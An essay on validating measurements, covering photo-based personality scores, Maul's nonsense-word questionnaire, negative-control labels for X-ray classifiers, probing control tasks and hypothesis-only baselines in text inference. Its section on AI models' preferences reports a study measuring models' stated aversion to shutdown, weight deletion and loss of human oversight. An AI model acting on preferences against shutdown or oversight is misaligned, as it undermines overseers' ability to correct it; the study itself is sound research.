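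### Two traits, two methods

Two scores can agree because they measure the same trait or because they share a method. Good lighting might raise every photo score a little, and a wish to make a good impression might raise several questionnaire scores. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, proposed separating these causes by measuring at least two traits by at least two methods and comparing all the correlations. Here are two invented results for agreeableness and conscientiousness.

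| Scores compared | Photos reflect the traits | Photos reflect something else |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness: photo and questionnaire | .50 | .15 |
| Conscientiousness: photo and questionnaire | .55 | .15 |
| Both traits by photo | .25 | .70 |
| Both traits by questionnaire | .25 | .25 |
| Photo agreeableness and questionnaire conscientiousness | .15 | .15 |
| Photo conscientiousness and questionnaire agreeableness | .15 | .15 |

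In the middle column, each photo score agrees best with the questionnaire for the same trait, which supports the view that the scores measure those traits. In the right-hand column, the two photo scores agree strongly with each other but hardly at all with their own questionnaires, so they probably both measure the same thing, perhaps attractiveness or picture quality. The table doesn't include pay, so these scores might still predict it very well, perhaps even better than the scores in the middle column.

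Kachur and colleagues report all of these correlations in their supplement. The MBA study fills only one row because the graduates did not answer a questionnaire.

| Scores compared | Kachur, men | Kachur, women | MBA, men | MBA, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness: photo and questionnaire | .21 | .24 | – | – |
| Conscientiousness: photo and questionnaire | .36 | .34 | – | – |
| Both traits by photo | .55 | .59 | −.30 | .51 |
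| Both traits by questionnaire | .41 | .40 | – | – |
| Photo agreeableness and questionnaire conscientiousness | .27 | .28 | – | – |
| Photo conscientiousness and questionnaire agreeableness | .15 | .20 | – | – |

The results for Kachur's volunteers fall between the invented patterns, though closer to the discouraging one. The conscientiousness scores from photographs agree best with the conscientiousness questionnaire. The agreeableness scores from photographs, however, agree slightly better with the conscientiousness questionnaire than with the agreeableness one. The differences are small enough to be chance, but a measure of agreeableness should agree much better with the agreeableness questionnaire.

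The two photo scores also agree with each other more than the two questionnaires do. Kachur and colleagues suggest that this could have a biological basis or come from consistent differences in picture quality. Age could also explain it, since the volunteers were between 18 and 60, and older adults tend to be more agreeable and conscientious and less neurotic. A network that only estimated age would predict all three traits better than chance, and its scores for agreeableness and conscientiousness would rise together while its score for neuroticism fell. The photo scores follow that pattern, most strongly among women, whose conscientiousness and neuroticism scores correlate at −.77.

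Among the male graduates, photo agreeableness and photo conscientiousness are negatively correlated, although the correlation was strongly positive among Kachur's men. Photo extraversion and photo openness correlate at .74, compared with −.09 among Kachur's men. Guenzel and colleagues describe their correlations as consistent with the earlier study, but they are consistent only in that several of the scores are correlated. The updated algorithm may work differently, or smiling American businessmen may differ from unsmiling Russian volunteers in ways that affect it. Either way, the original accuracy figures are a poor guide to how well the scores measure these men's personalities. The high correlation between extraversion and openness also complicates the results on pay, because extraversion predicts higher pay and openness predicts lower pay, so the prediction depends partly on the small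 difference between the two scores.

The team could easily fill in the empty cells by giving 400 of the graduates a standard questionnaire. They could then estimate each correlation to within about .1, which would be enough to distinguish the two invented patterns.

### Looking trustworthy

People answering a questionnaire describe how they see themselves, while an interviewer judging a face gives an impression. A model can predict those impressions accurately without being accurate about character.

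In *Tracking historical changes in perceived trustworthiness in Western Europe*, Safra, Chevallier and colleagues (2020) built such a model, the portrait-scoring algorithm mentioned earlier. They trained it on computer-generated faces designed to look more or less trustworthy, so that it would use facial muscle movements, such as smiling, to estimate how trustworthy a viewer would find a face. They then applied it to 1,962 English portraits painted between 1505 and 2016 and to 4,106 portraits from a second, Western European collection. Estimated trustworthiness rose slightly over the centuries in both collections.

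The paper's original title referred to "trustworthiness". After readers complained, the team changed this to "perceived trustworthiness" throughout. In *Author Correction*, Safra, Chevallier and colleagues (2022) state that the algorithm doesn't measure whether anyone is actually trustworthy.

The new name doesn't settle how well the model predicts impressions. Rory Spanton and Olivia Guest point out in *Measuring Trustworthiness or Automating Physiognomy?* that the model's scores correlate only .22 with people's ratings of real faces. Safra and colleagues reply in the corrected text that a small correlation is expected because the training faces were bald and had no skin texture. That explains the low correlation, but the model still predicts these ratings weakly. They also chose not to check the model against people's ratings of the portraits, because old clothes and painting styles might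 sway the raters. *Using portraits to quantify the changes of generalized social trust*, a replication study, accordingly describes the target as the rating people would give if they were blind to such historical cues. Researchers could get closer to that by showing raters only the face, but raters would still see the painting style.

In the corrected article, Safra and colleagues still infer from more trustworthy-looking faces that people in a society trust one another more. Spanton and Guest object that the two are separate, since people smile when they are uncomfortable or want to deceive. If smiling in portraits became more fashionable, the scores would rise whether or not trust had grown. To support their inference, Safra and colleagues analyzed 2,277 selfies from six cities and found that faces scored higher in places where surveys report more trust. However, surveyed trust varied only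 between the cities, so this is closer to six observations than to 2,277. Customs about smiling for the camera also differ between cities such as Moscow and São Paulo.

The LinkedIn study would benefit from the same distinction. Raters could judge how conscientious or outgoing each graduate *looked*, which would provide a third method to compare with the photo scores and a questionnaire. If the photo scores still predicted pay among people with similar questionnaire scores, but not among people who made similar impressions, employers' reactions would explain the link better than personality would. Guenzel and colleagues say that how others perceive a person's personality is beyond the scope of their paper.

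The answer matters most for hiring. The abstract of the 2025 version called the Photo Big 5 "suitable for wide adoption in academic research and hiring processes", but the 2026 abstract omits this phrase. Both versions raise ethical concerns about screening applicants this way, and the 2025 text warns readers not to take the research as advocating it. The team's main objection is that people can't easily change their faces. Someone who worked hard to become more conscientious might get no credit, because the change might not show in a photograph. This objection assumes the scores measure personality, at least roughly. If they mostly measure which faces employers have favored, a firm that hires by them will repeat those preferences, and the careers of the people it hires will then seem to confirm that the scores work.

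## A questionnaire about a nonsense word

The obvious way to check the LinkedIn scores is against a personality questionnaire, which itself needs checking. Psychologists usually calculate how consistently people answer the questionnaire's items, correlate the total score with other measures, and run a factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying quantities (factors) that would account for the correlations between items. In "Rethinking traditional methods of survey validation" (2017), the psychometrician Andrew Maul applied all three checks to questionnaires about nothing.

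Maul started with the psychologist Carol Dweck's growth mindset scale, which has eight statements about intelligence. Four say that people can change it, and four say that they can't. He replaced "intelligence" with "gavagai", a word the philosopher W. V. Quine invented for a thought experiment about translation, and gave the altered scale to 400 people. Respondents might still have answered according to whether things in general can change, so he prepared two versions with even less content. One used *Lorem ipsum*, the scrambled Latin that designers use as filler, and the other had item numbers but no statements. *A valid and reliable measure of nothing* (Arias et al., 2020) summarizes his findings.

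| Version | Example of an item | Cronbach's alpha | Common variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonsense word | "You can always substantially change how gavagai you are" | .91 | 99%, by two factors |
| Filler Latin | "Sale mollis qualisque eum id, molestie constituto ei ius" | .96 | 92%, by one factor |
| No statement | "1." | .96 | 98%, by one factor |

Cronbach's alpha is the usual index of consistency, and many researchers are satisfied with .80. The gavagai scores also correlated .41 with scores on Dweck's original scale, which in an ordinary paper would be taken as convergent evidence. Their correlations with agreeableness and openness were only .09, barely distinguishable from chance with 400 people. Maul concluded that favorable results like these should be treated as "a default expectation for survey response data", not as evidence that a questionnaire measures anything in particular.

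### How answers to nothing get a high alpha

For a questionnaire with *k* items, the formula is:

alpha = *k* / (*k* − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances / variance of the total score)

If the items are uncorrelated, the variance of the total is the sum of the item variances, and alpha is 0. If people who score high on one item tend to score high on the others, the total varies more, and alpha rises. For example, if four items each have a variance of 1 and every pair correlates .50, the total has a variance of 4 + 12 × 0.5 = 10, because each of the six pairs counts twice. Alpha is then 4/3 × (1 − 4/10) = .80. Eight such items would give an alpha of .89, even though the individual items are no better.

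The formula for alpha doesn't depend on why the items correlate. Suppose that people answer eight meaningless statements on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree). Half of them habitually agree, and choose between 4 and 5 by tossing a coin for each item. The other half choose between 2 and 3 in the same way. Each item has a variance of 1.25, of which 1 comes from the habit and 0.25 from the coin. The eight item variances add up to 10. In the total, the coin tosses largely cancel out but the habit accumulates, so the variance is 64 × 1 + 8 × 0.25 = 66. Alpha is 8/7 × (1 − 10/66), or .97. The answers are very consistent, but they reflect only a habit of agreeing. Alpha also doesn't show whether the items share a single factor. It is only a lower bound on the reliability of the total, as Sijtsma and Pfadt point out in *Rejoinder*.

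This could explain the results for the filler Latin and the empty items, but not the gavagai result. Half of the gavagai statements were negative, and Maul reversed the scores on those before the analysis. In the invented example, reversing four of the eight items would give everybody about the same total, so the variance of the total would drop to 2 and alpha would be 8/7 × (1 − 10/2), or about −4.6. Maul's alpha was .91, so most respondents must have treated "you can change it" and "you can't change it" as opposites, which means they were reading the statements.

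### What people took "gavagai" to mean

Rhemtulla, Borsboom and van Bork (2017), in *How to Measure Nothing*, doubted that the gavagai questionnaire measured nothing. Perhaps each person replaced the word with a trait they chose and answered sensibly about that. The eight items are nearly the same question in different words, so anyone who settled on a meaning would answer them all alike. Each score would then reflect how changeable that person thinks their chosen trait is, even if no two people chose the same one.

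Arias et al. tested this by repeating the study with 610 Americans and asking them afterwards whether they had given the word a meaning.

| Meaning given to "gavagai" | People | Alpha | Correlation with the intelligence version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 77 | .97 | .94 |
| Personality | 109 | .97 | .65 |
| Something else | 310 | .94 | .43 |
| None | 114 | .55 | .21 |

About 81% of respondents had supplied a meaning for "gavagai", and nearly all of the consistency came from their answers. Among the rest, people who agreed that gavagai can change also tended to agree that it can't, as people with a habit of agreeing would. The overall correlation of .54 with the intelligence version combined very different groups.

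One weakness is the order of the questions. Everyone answered the gavagai items, then the same eight items about intelligence, and then the question about meaning. Some of the 77 people who said "intelligence" may have got the idea from the intelligence items. People who noticed that they had answered consistently may also have been more likely to think they had meant something. Asking half the sample about the meaning straight after the gavagai items would have shown how much the order mattered.

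Private meanings are a less likely explanation when the whole item is gibberish. In a second experiment, Arias et al. asked 548 people how accurately seven made-up adjectives, such as "cethonit" and "wirington", described them. Alpha was .89, compared with .91 for seven real adjectives about extraversion. A single factor fitted the fake adjectives better than the real ones (.99 against .85, on an index where 1 is perfect). This is because the real adjectives cover different sides of extraversion, such as talkativeness and boldness.

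Arias et al. then tried a different kind of model, one that sorts people into types instead of placing them along a scale. For the real adjectives, the scale fitted better. For the fake ones, three types fitted much better: 51% of people scattered their answers, 41% mostly chose "very inaccurate", and 8% stayed near the midpoint. So a factor analysis can fit almost perfectly when there is no underlying scale on which people differ. (Arias et al. treat the second type as a response style, but "very inaccurate" is also a reasonable answer for someone who has never heard of being wirington.)

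The instructions may have encouraged this. Maul told people that there were no right or wrong answers, and asked them to go with their gut feelings and not look up unfamiliar words. In *Can formal methods provide (necessary and) sufficient conditions for measurement?*, Mari (2017) wonders what would have happened if Maul had asked them to think twice and let them answer "don't know". Mari works on physical measurement and doubts that the same thing could happen there. A thermometer works even if the patient doesn't understand it, but a questionnaire depends on the respondent understanding the items.

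### Did the usual checks fail?

Rhemtulla and colleagues think the checks did what they were designed to do. Alpha and factor analysis use only the correlations between items. They don't test whether the items are about the right attribute, which researchers have already assumed when they run them. Questionnaires can also fail the checks, and researchers often have to cut and reword items before one passes. Rhemtulla and colleagues would have been more impressed if a random selection of unrelated items had passed. Arias et al. included seven unrelated statements and found no factor in them, but they took the statements from a set that an earlier researcher had chosen for being nearly uncorrelated, so this result was almost guaranteed.

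In their commentary, Rhemtulla and colleagues also separate two claims about a questionnaire. The weaker claim is that some psychological attribute causes the differences in people's answers, which may well be true of the gavagai scale. The stronger claim is that the attribute named in the questionnaire's title causes them. Supporting the stronger claim would require showing that scores vary with real differences in people's theories of gavagai. Nobody has such a theory, so Rhemtulla and colleagues expect a search for this evidence to find nothing beyond reliability, and they think Maul's results support that expectation.

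This defends the statistics better than the researchers who use them. A researcher who believed in gavagai would have reported the .41 correlation as support, even though it came from two questionnaires with the same sentences and answer options. Campbell and Fiske's matrix would have required a second method. Maul left out such tests because he was criticizing common practice, and many questionnaires are never put through them. In *Measuring Well What Is Ill Defined?* (2017), Torres Irribarra agrees with him that researchers use the three standard checks to justify questionnaires in applied settings such as holding schools accountable. He also recalls the psychologist Gordon Allport's 1935 remark that attitudes were "measured more successfully than they are defined". But he objects to treating validation purely as an attempt to refute a theory, because this ignores what a questionnaire is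 for. Another commentary, *Likert or Not, Survey (In)validation Requires Explicit Theories and True Grit* (2017), also disputes Maul's demonstration somewhat but strongly endorses his message.

Maul claimed less than some of his critics implied. He wrote in a note that the checks can expose a bad questionnaire, but that researchers can't rely on them to do so. He wanted researchers to define an attribute separately from the test for it, and to treat its existence as a hypothesis. Michael Kane, a leading validity theorist, resisted the call for theories about how attributes cause answers, on the grounds that causes are hard to establish. In his reply to the commentaries, Maul argued that this difficulty was no reason to avoid such theories. Fitting a suitable statistical model could help test them, and so could interviewing people about how they arrived at their answers, which is roughly what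 Arias et al. later did with one question.

### Does the attribute have to exist?

Maul's advice fits a strict definition of validity. In *The Concept of Validity*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) hold that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the test's results. A thermometer is valid for temperature because temperature exists and changes in it make the mercury rise or fall. Correlations with other tests are at most evidence that both conditions are met.

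On this account, the gavagai scale is not a valid measure of gavagai, because the word refers to nothing, and no further correlation could make it one. The scale might be a valid measure of something else, such as a belief that people can change, and the fake adjectives might be a valid measure of a response style. Renaming a score can therefore turn a false claim about what it measures into a true one.

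Nobody can check the first condition directly. Zhao's *Measuring the non-existent* discusses a problem raised by the philosopher Hasok Chang, which is that if we can only access an attribute by measuring it, we have nothing independent to calibrate the measurement against. Borsboom and colleagues could answer that they are defining validity, not explaining how to prove it, and that a test can be valid even if nobody can show it, just as a defendant can be guilty without proof. That answer is fair, but it doesn't help a researcher choose between two tests for anxiety.

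The second condition also has a problem, because most studies compare different people at one time. If Ann is more extraverted than Bob and scores higher, it doesn't follow that Ann's score would rise if she became more extraverted. In *What is causal about individual differences?*, Borsboom (2015) responds to the philosopher Weinberger, who argues that an attribute can cause test scores only if a change in the attribute within a person would change that person's score.

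Cronbach and Meehl had held instead that a construct gets its meaning from a network of lawful relations. On their view, nobody has to establish in advance that gavagai exists. If scores on the scale obeyed laws that a theory had predicted, and the laws held up under new methods, "gavagai" would come to name something, much as "temperature" did. But there is no theory of gavagai yet, and therefore no network, so a careful follower of Cronbach and Meehl would also reject the scale.

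Few psychological constructs, however, have had theories that strong. Zhao quotes Cronbach complaining in 1980 that the typical validation report had become "an unordered array of correlations", and correlations of .41 with one scale and .09 with two others fit that description. A network can also be internally consistent and still be wrong. Cronbach and Meehl themselves accepted that someone who rejects a test author's theory can't accept the author's validation. If all the correlations come from questionnaires, a shared response habit could produce the whole network. The network view gives researchers something to do next, but it is easier to satisfy by accident than the causal account.

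Zhao prefers to start with what a scale is used for. A company whose customer satisfaction survey predicts loyalty and profit can call the survey valid for that purpose without deciding whether each customer has a definite quantity of satisfaction. By this standard even a gavagai scale could be valid, for example if a survey firm used it to find people who agree with everything. But Zhao adds that such success is no evidence that the named attribute exists. The gavagai scale would identify careless respondents very well even though gavagai is a fiction. This weakens the argument of the psychologists McCrae and John, whom Zhao quotes, that the Big Five must be real because it is hard to see how fictions could explain real-life outcomes.

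### What AI models prefer

Researchers now give AI models questionnaires too. Anthropic has promised to ask each model about its retirement before withdrawing it, and to publish the answers. Several teams have tried to measure models' preferences more systematically, and they disagree. One found that the preferences are coherent, and more so in larger models. Another found coherent preferences in only 10.4% of the model-category combinations it tested.

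These teams used different models, different outcomes and different methods of asking. In August 2026 an independent researcher, Jason Hung, pointed out that each family of instruments had been checked only against itself, much as Maul's questionnaires were consistent only with themselves. Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, kept the models and the outcomes the same and changed only the instrument. Eight models faced 15 outcomes, such as shutdown, repetitive work and losing memory between conversations, through five instruments, with five repetitions of each:

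- choosing between two described outcomes;
- collecting points until a stated cost, graded in numbers, becomes too high;
- the same task with the cost graded in words;
- giving a rate at which one outcome trades against another;
- predicting which of two outcomes the model is about to choose.

Hung then divided up the variation in the scores with a method that Cronbach and others published in 1972. Suppose one model is more averse to shutdown than another. If the difference appears with every instrument, it counts as a stable difference between the models. If it disappears or reverses when the instrument changes, it counts as an instrument effect. The stable part had a variance of 0.0279 and the instrument effect 0.1963, so the instrument's share was:

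0.1963 / (0.1963 + 0.0279) ≈ 87.6%

In 200 simulated datasets with no instrument effect, the share averaged 27.8% from noise alone and never exceeded 44.2%. Removing any one instrument or any one model from the real data left the share between 78% and 93%.

The 87.6% measures only differences between models, so a dislike that all the models shared would not affect it. But the corresponding ratio for the ordering of outcomes that the models share, using Hung's figures, is 0.3124 / (0.3124 + 0.1883), or 62%, so the shared preferences also depend heavily on how the question is asked.

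Instruments with nearly the same question agreed with each other, as Maul's eight items did. Choosing and predicting the choice gave almost identical orderings (a correlation of .99), and the two cost tasks correlated at .86. But choosing correlated at .01 with the numerical cost task and −.29 with the verbal one. Hung wrote part of the wording for the verbal task and concedes that a scoring error could have reversed its direction, but that would not explain the .01 correlation with the numerical task.

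Reliability across instruments was .89 for preferences about keeping or losing human oversight, above the .80 that psychologists conventionally expect of a measure used to decide individual cases. It was zero for four other outcomes, including deletion of a model's weights and leaving a distressing conversation. Hung estimates that a researcher would need about 38 instruments to reach .80 for a model's whole profile.

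The main analysis covers only five of the eight models, because the method needs a score in every cell. Claude was one of the three excluded. It refused 18.4% of the scored questions and answered exactly zero whenever Hung asked for a rate of exchange. Gemini was included even though 96% of its exchange rates were zero. Hung rescaled each model's scores on each instrument to the same spread, which would magnify any small differences in Gemini's answers. The rescaling probably adds to the instrument effect, but it can't be the main cause, since the share stayed above 80% whichever instrument Hung removed.

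The models may still have preferences. Zhao cites the philosopher Eran Tal, who points out that when two measurement procedures disagree, it is often unclear whether one is inaccurate or they measure different things. A model might have one stable disposition that governs choices between descriptions and another that governs trading points against penalties, in which case "preference" would be one name for two attributes. Or the answers might depend only on the format of each prompt, as the answers to the fake adjectives seem to have depended on response styles. Rhemtulla and colleagues recommended observing behavior as well as collecting self-reports. Hung had designed an instrument that would do this by attaching a penalty or a reward to a model's choice within a task, but did not build it in time for the study.

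## Knee X-rays that "predict" beer drinking

Maul tested the usual checks on questionnaires by applying them to items that meant nothing. Researchers can test an image classifier in much the same way, by training it to predict something the image shouldn't show. Brandon Hill, Frances Koback and Peter Schilling did this in *The risk of shortcutting in deep learning algorithms for medical imaging research* (2024). They trained networks to predict from a knee X-ray whether the person avoided beer or refried beans.

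The X-rays came from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a US government-funded study whose participants also answered questions about their diet. Popular Science's *AI thought knee X-rays could tell if you drink beer* reports over 25,000 X-rays, while New Hampshire Public Radio's *Dartmouth study shows AI could be ‘double-edged sword’ in medical research* (2024) gives 5,000, which may be the number of participants. The team used ResNet18, a small standard network for images. According to Health Imaging's *How AI 'cheating' could impact algorithm reliability*, the AUROC was 0.73 for beer and 0.63 for refried beans. The scores are modest, but the team says they are not due to chance.

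### What the networks could have used

The X-rays came from several clinical centers. In *Algorithmic shortcutting in medical image analysis*, Koback, Hill and colleagues (2024) had already found that a network could identify the center with over 95% accuracy, and that the centers' patients differed demographically. In *Knee Imaging Biomarkers for Sex and Race*, Yi, Xin and colleagues (2023) trained networks on 9,582 X-rays from the same study. The AUROC was 0.99 for sex and 0.98 for telling white from non-white participants, though radiologists can't reliably see either in a knee. Center, sex and race could all help to predict diet if, say, men drink more beer than women, or beans are more popular in one city.

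A yes/no feature on its own gives an AUROC of 0.5 plus half the difference between its frequencies in the two groups. Suppose 75% of the people who avoided beer were women, compared with 35% of the rest. Sex alone would then give an AUROC of 0.5 + 0.40/2 = 0.70. Reaching 0.73 would take a difference of 46 percentage points, so the model seems more likely to have combined several weaker clues.

Hill and his coauthors tried removing the differences between sites and between manufacturers, but the networks picked up other patterns. Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer* calls these attempts only marginally successful. This is unsurprising, because the clues overlap. A center has its own machines, replaces them in particular years and serves a particular population, so removing one clue leaves much of the same information in the others. The team also found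 that a network could learn to predict the year of an X-ray, but they point out that this doesn't show the beer network did so.

Unlike a source artifact, sex affects the knee itself. On 150 X-rays from two outside centers, Yi and colleagues' networks still scored 0.91 for sex, but only 0.79 for race. A beer network that relied on sex could therefore pass a test at a new hospital where men also drank more beer, but passing would not show that beer changes the knee.

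### Choosing a control label

Beer and beans served here as negative-control targets, which are labels that the input should not carry. The idea comes from epidemiology. Bots, Schultze and colleagues (2026), in *Negative controls and how to use them*, give two conditions for a good control: it has no causal connection with the variable under study, and it is open to the same biases as the variable it replaces. For an image classifier, the procedure is as follows:

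1. List the ways an image could predict the real label without showing the condition of interest, such as through the hospital, the scanner, or the patient's age or sex.
2. Find a second label that the image shouldn't show, but that is related to hospital, scanner, age and sex about as strongly as the real label is.
3. Train the same kind of network on the same images to predict the second label, with the same number of examples and the same amount of tuning.
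4. Compare the scores. If they are equal, the hospital and the other variables are enough to explain the real score. If the control score is near chance, they probably contribute little.

The comparison depends on the matching in step 2. Suppose 80% of sick patients and 20% of healthy ones come from hospital A, while 55% of tea drinkers and 45% of other people do. A network that can detect only the hospital will have an AUROC of 0.80 for the disease and 0.55 for tea, and a careless reader will attribute the difference to the disease. The choice of trait matters a lot, since an AUROC of 0.68 for some disease would look good compared with the Dartmouth score for beans but worthless compared with the score for beer.

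Researchers can check the match by predicting both labels from the recorded hospital, scanner, age and sex, without the images. They should test one variable at a time, because a network may detect a patient's sex more easily than which scanner was used. Bots and colleagues advise deciding in advance how closely the control must match and what will count as a null result. *Rethinking Machine Learning Model Evaluation in Pathology* (2022) suggests adding a partial-input baseline, such as a cancer detector trained only on background without tissue.

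### When success is not damning

Beer drinking may not meet the first condition. It can affect weight, and a high body mass index is an accepted risk factor for knee osteoarthritis. An X-ray might therefore contain a real but indirect trace of beer drinking.

Beer drinking may be linked to knee osteoarthritis even after accounting for weight. *Beer and wine consumption and risk of knee or hip osteoarthritis* (Muthuri, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) compared 1,001 people who had knee osteoarthritis with 933 who had none in the knee or hip. After adjustment for weight and other factors, the odds of knee osteoarthritis were 1.93 times as high among people who drank at least 20 half pints of beer a week as among those who drank none. But the evidence on alcohol and arthritis is inconsistent, and *No association between alcohol consumption and hip osteoarthritis* (Patel, Khan and colleagues, 2026)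 found no link for the hip.

Arthritis is unlikely to explain much of the 0.73. The network predicted beer drinking without adjusting for other factors, so the relevant figures are Muthuri and colleagues' unadjusted ones, in which 53% of people who drank no beer had knee osteoarthritis, compared with 51% of those who drank some. Using arthritis alone to pick out the non-drinkers would give an AUROC of about 0.51. Weight could contribute more, and researchers could test whether the network still predicts beer drinking among people of similar weight. Refried beans are a safer control, since there is even less reason to expect them to affect a knee.

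A control can also mislead when the model predicts it from something unrelated to the real label. If beer drinking is closely related to sex and fractures are not, the beer result is no reason to distrust a fracture detector. *Negative controls*, a paper on the method's pitfalls, adds that a control result near zero isn't always reassuring, because two opposing biases may have canceled out.

### Shuffled labels

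Researchers who can't find a suitable control label can make one by shuffling the real labels at random. A network may still memorize the training images, but the shuffled label of a new image has nothing to do with its content, so the AUROC on test images averages 0.5. A score well above that points to a mistake, such as testing on images that were also used for training.

Shuffling all the labels together also breaks their link with the source, so it misses source artifacts, as Wu and Zhang's check did. Researchers can fix this by shuffling labels within each source. If the suspected confounder is sex, for example, they shuffle the women's labels among the women and the men's among the men, as *Causality-based tests to detect the influence of confounders* (2019) explains. Each group then keeps its original share of positives.

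Suppose two hospitals each supply 1,000 images, and 80% of the patients at hospital A and 20% at hospital B have a disease. The table shows the best accuracy that two imaginary networks could reach after retraining on each set of labels.

| Labels | Network that can detect only the hospital | Network that can detect only the disease |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 80% | 100% |
| Shuffled across both hospitals | 50% | 50% |
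| Shuffled within each hospital | 80% | 68% |

The network that detects the disease scores 68% without detecting the hospital because disease and hospital are correlated. Of the sick patients, 80% are at hospital A, where 80% of the shuffled labels are positive, and 20% are at hospital B, where 20% are. A sick patient's shuffled label is therefore positive 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the time. So a network can score above chance after shuffling within hospitals without having used the hospital. The drop from the original score is more informative, because the network that detects only the hospital loses nothing, while the one that detects the disease loses 32 points. If label and source match perfectly, as in the retinal study, shuffling within a source only swaps identical labels, so the test can't separate the two explanations.

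Chaibub Neto (2018), in *Using permutations to detect, quantify and correct for confounding*, tried the method on simulated data with no disease signal. The AUROC with the original labels was about 0.75, within the range of scores after shuffling, as expected. Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues (2018), in *Using permutations to assess confounding in machine learning applications for digital health*, then used real phone recordings of people walking, some of whom had Parkinson's disease. The patients were usually older than the healthy volunteers. The classifiers' AUROCs were above 0.81, and still about 0.7 after the team shuffled labels within six groups based on age and sex. The team estimated that the disease signal alone would give an AUROC of about 0.66. When they used only patients and volunteers matched on age and sex, the scores after shuffling fell to about 0.5.

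Shuffling labels within groups gives a control label that matches the original label on every variable used to form the groups, but not on unrecorded variables. Broad groups also make the test less sensitive. When the team divided participants into only two age bands, the test missed a good part of the age signal. A real control label such as beer drinking is harder to match to the original label, but the two may share unrecorded influences, such as income.

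### Random tags for words

Researchers who study how language models work internally face a similar problem. They often train a probe, a small classifier that uses a model's internal numbers for a word to predict something about the word, such as whether it is a noun or a verb. The probe may be accurate because the model represents grammar, or because the probe learned the task from its own training examples.

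Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave every distinct word one of 45 grammatical tags at random. If "love" gets the tag for adverbs, it counts as an adverb in every sentence. Unlike fully shuffled labels, a probe can predict these tags in new sentences, but only by memorizing each word's tag. Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on this control task. They tested probes on the first layer of ELMo, an early language model.

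| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The probes are almost equally accurate on real tags, but the one with 1,000 hidden units is much better at memorizing, so its 97.3% is weaker evidence about ELMo. Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. A linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer than on its first (96.6% against 97.2%), but more selective (31.4 against 26.0). The slightly higher accuracy on the first layer may only mean that a probe can identify individual words more easily there.

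Low selectivity shows only that a probe could have memorized the real tags. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that the control task is too unlike language, because a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb, but its random tag never changes. Selectivity can also conflict with other evidence. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a new kind of probe was 74.48% accurate on random tags, which made it the least selective of those compared. Another test in the same paper had suggested the opposite, and the paper questions the assumption that success on random tags can come only from the probe.

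### Probes on untrained networks

Another control keeps the real labels but replaces the language model with a network of the same design that has random weights and so has learned nothing. This network is the equivalent of the dead salmon that gave *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) its name. In a 2009 experiment, researchers put the salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Because a standard analysis ran many comparisons without correcting for their number, it found "active" spots in the salmon's brain.

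The paper compares trained networks with 100 randomized ones on three tasks. If the trained network beats all 100, the *p*-value is 1/101, or about 0.01.

- **Sentiment of film reviews:** Probes on every layer of BERT, a widely used language model, did much better than guessing. No layer was statistically distinguishable from the randomized networks, though the later layers came closer.
- **Parts of speech:** Only BERT's middle layers beat the randomized networks.
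- **Locations of places:** Probes predicted latitude and longitude from a small model's numbers for place names. They explained about 45% of the variation before the first layer and about 38% after all the layers had been randomized. The final layers of the trained model clearly beat the randomized ones.

Random layers do so well because they preserve much of the information about which words are in the text. A probe can learn that "terrible" usually appears in bad reviews even if the network has learned nothing about reviews. The sentiment labels are meaningful and the text contains the sentiment, so the probe's accuracy is real, but it doesn't show that the network computed the sentiment. In the location task, the numbers that enter the first layer had already been trained, so that comparison tests only what the later layers add.

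*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses both random labels and shuffling within groups as controls. Its probes predict which internal states from a model's step-by-step reasoning will lead to the right answer when researchers copy them into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting only a state's position. One control gives all the states at a position the same random label, and the other shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes beat the shuffled control, by an average AUROC of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other. Position alone therefore can't explain their success, though the probes might still be detecting which problems are easy.

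## Text inference solved from half the text

A partial-input baseline keeps the label and removes part of the input, whereas the control experiments on knee X-rays kept the picture and replaced the label. Two of the best-known examples come from research on natural language inference, in which a program decides how two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, are related. If the premise is "Two dogs are running through a field", then "There are animals outdoors" follows from it (entailment), "The pets are sitting on a couch" contradicts it (contradiction), and "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" might be true or false (neutral). People mostly agree on such answers, so the labels name something definite, but the way people wrote the examples often made it possible to predict the label from half the text.

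### Sentences written to order

*A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (2015) introduced SNLI, a collection of 570,152 sentence pairs. Online workers read a photograph's caption and wrote three new sentences: one definitely true given the caption, one that might be true and one definitely false. The workers therefore knew each sentence's label before writing it.

People who write thousands of sentences this way fall into habits. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) found that workers often produced an entailment by making the caption more general, changing "dog" to "animal" or "guitar" to "instrument". For a neutral sentence, they added a reason or a purpose. For a contradiction, they used a word like "nobody" or said that someone was asleep, which rules out almost any activity. The workers' instructions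 included the three sentences about dogs, which may have taught them some of these habits.

Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, counted how often particular words appeared with each label. All 52 hypotheses containing "Nobody" were contradictions, as were 88% of the 108 containing "sleeping". Both teams then trained classifiers on the hypotheses alone. They also used MultiNLI, a later collection with premises from more varied sources, such as fiction and telephone calls.

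| Accuracy | SNLI | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Always choosing the most common label | 34.3% | 35.4% |
| Hypothesis only, Gururangan and colleagues | 67.0% | 53.9% |
| Hypothesis only, Poliak and colleagues | 69.0% | 55.5% |
| Both sentences, best model at the time | 89.3% | 80.6% |

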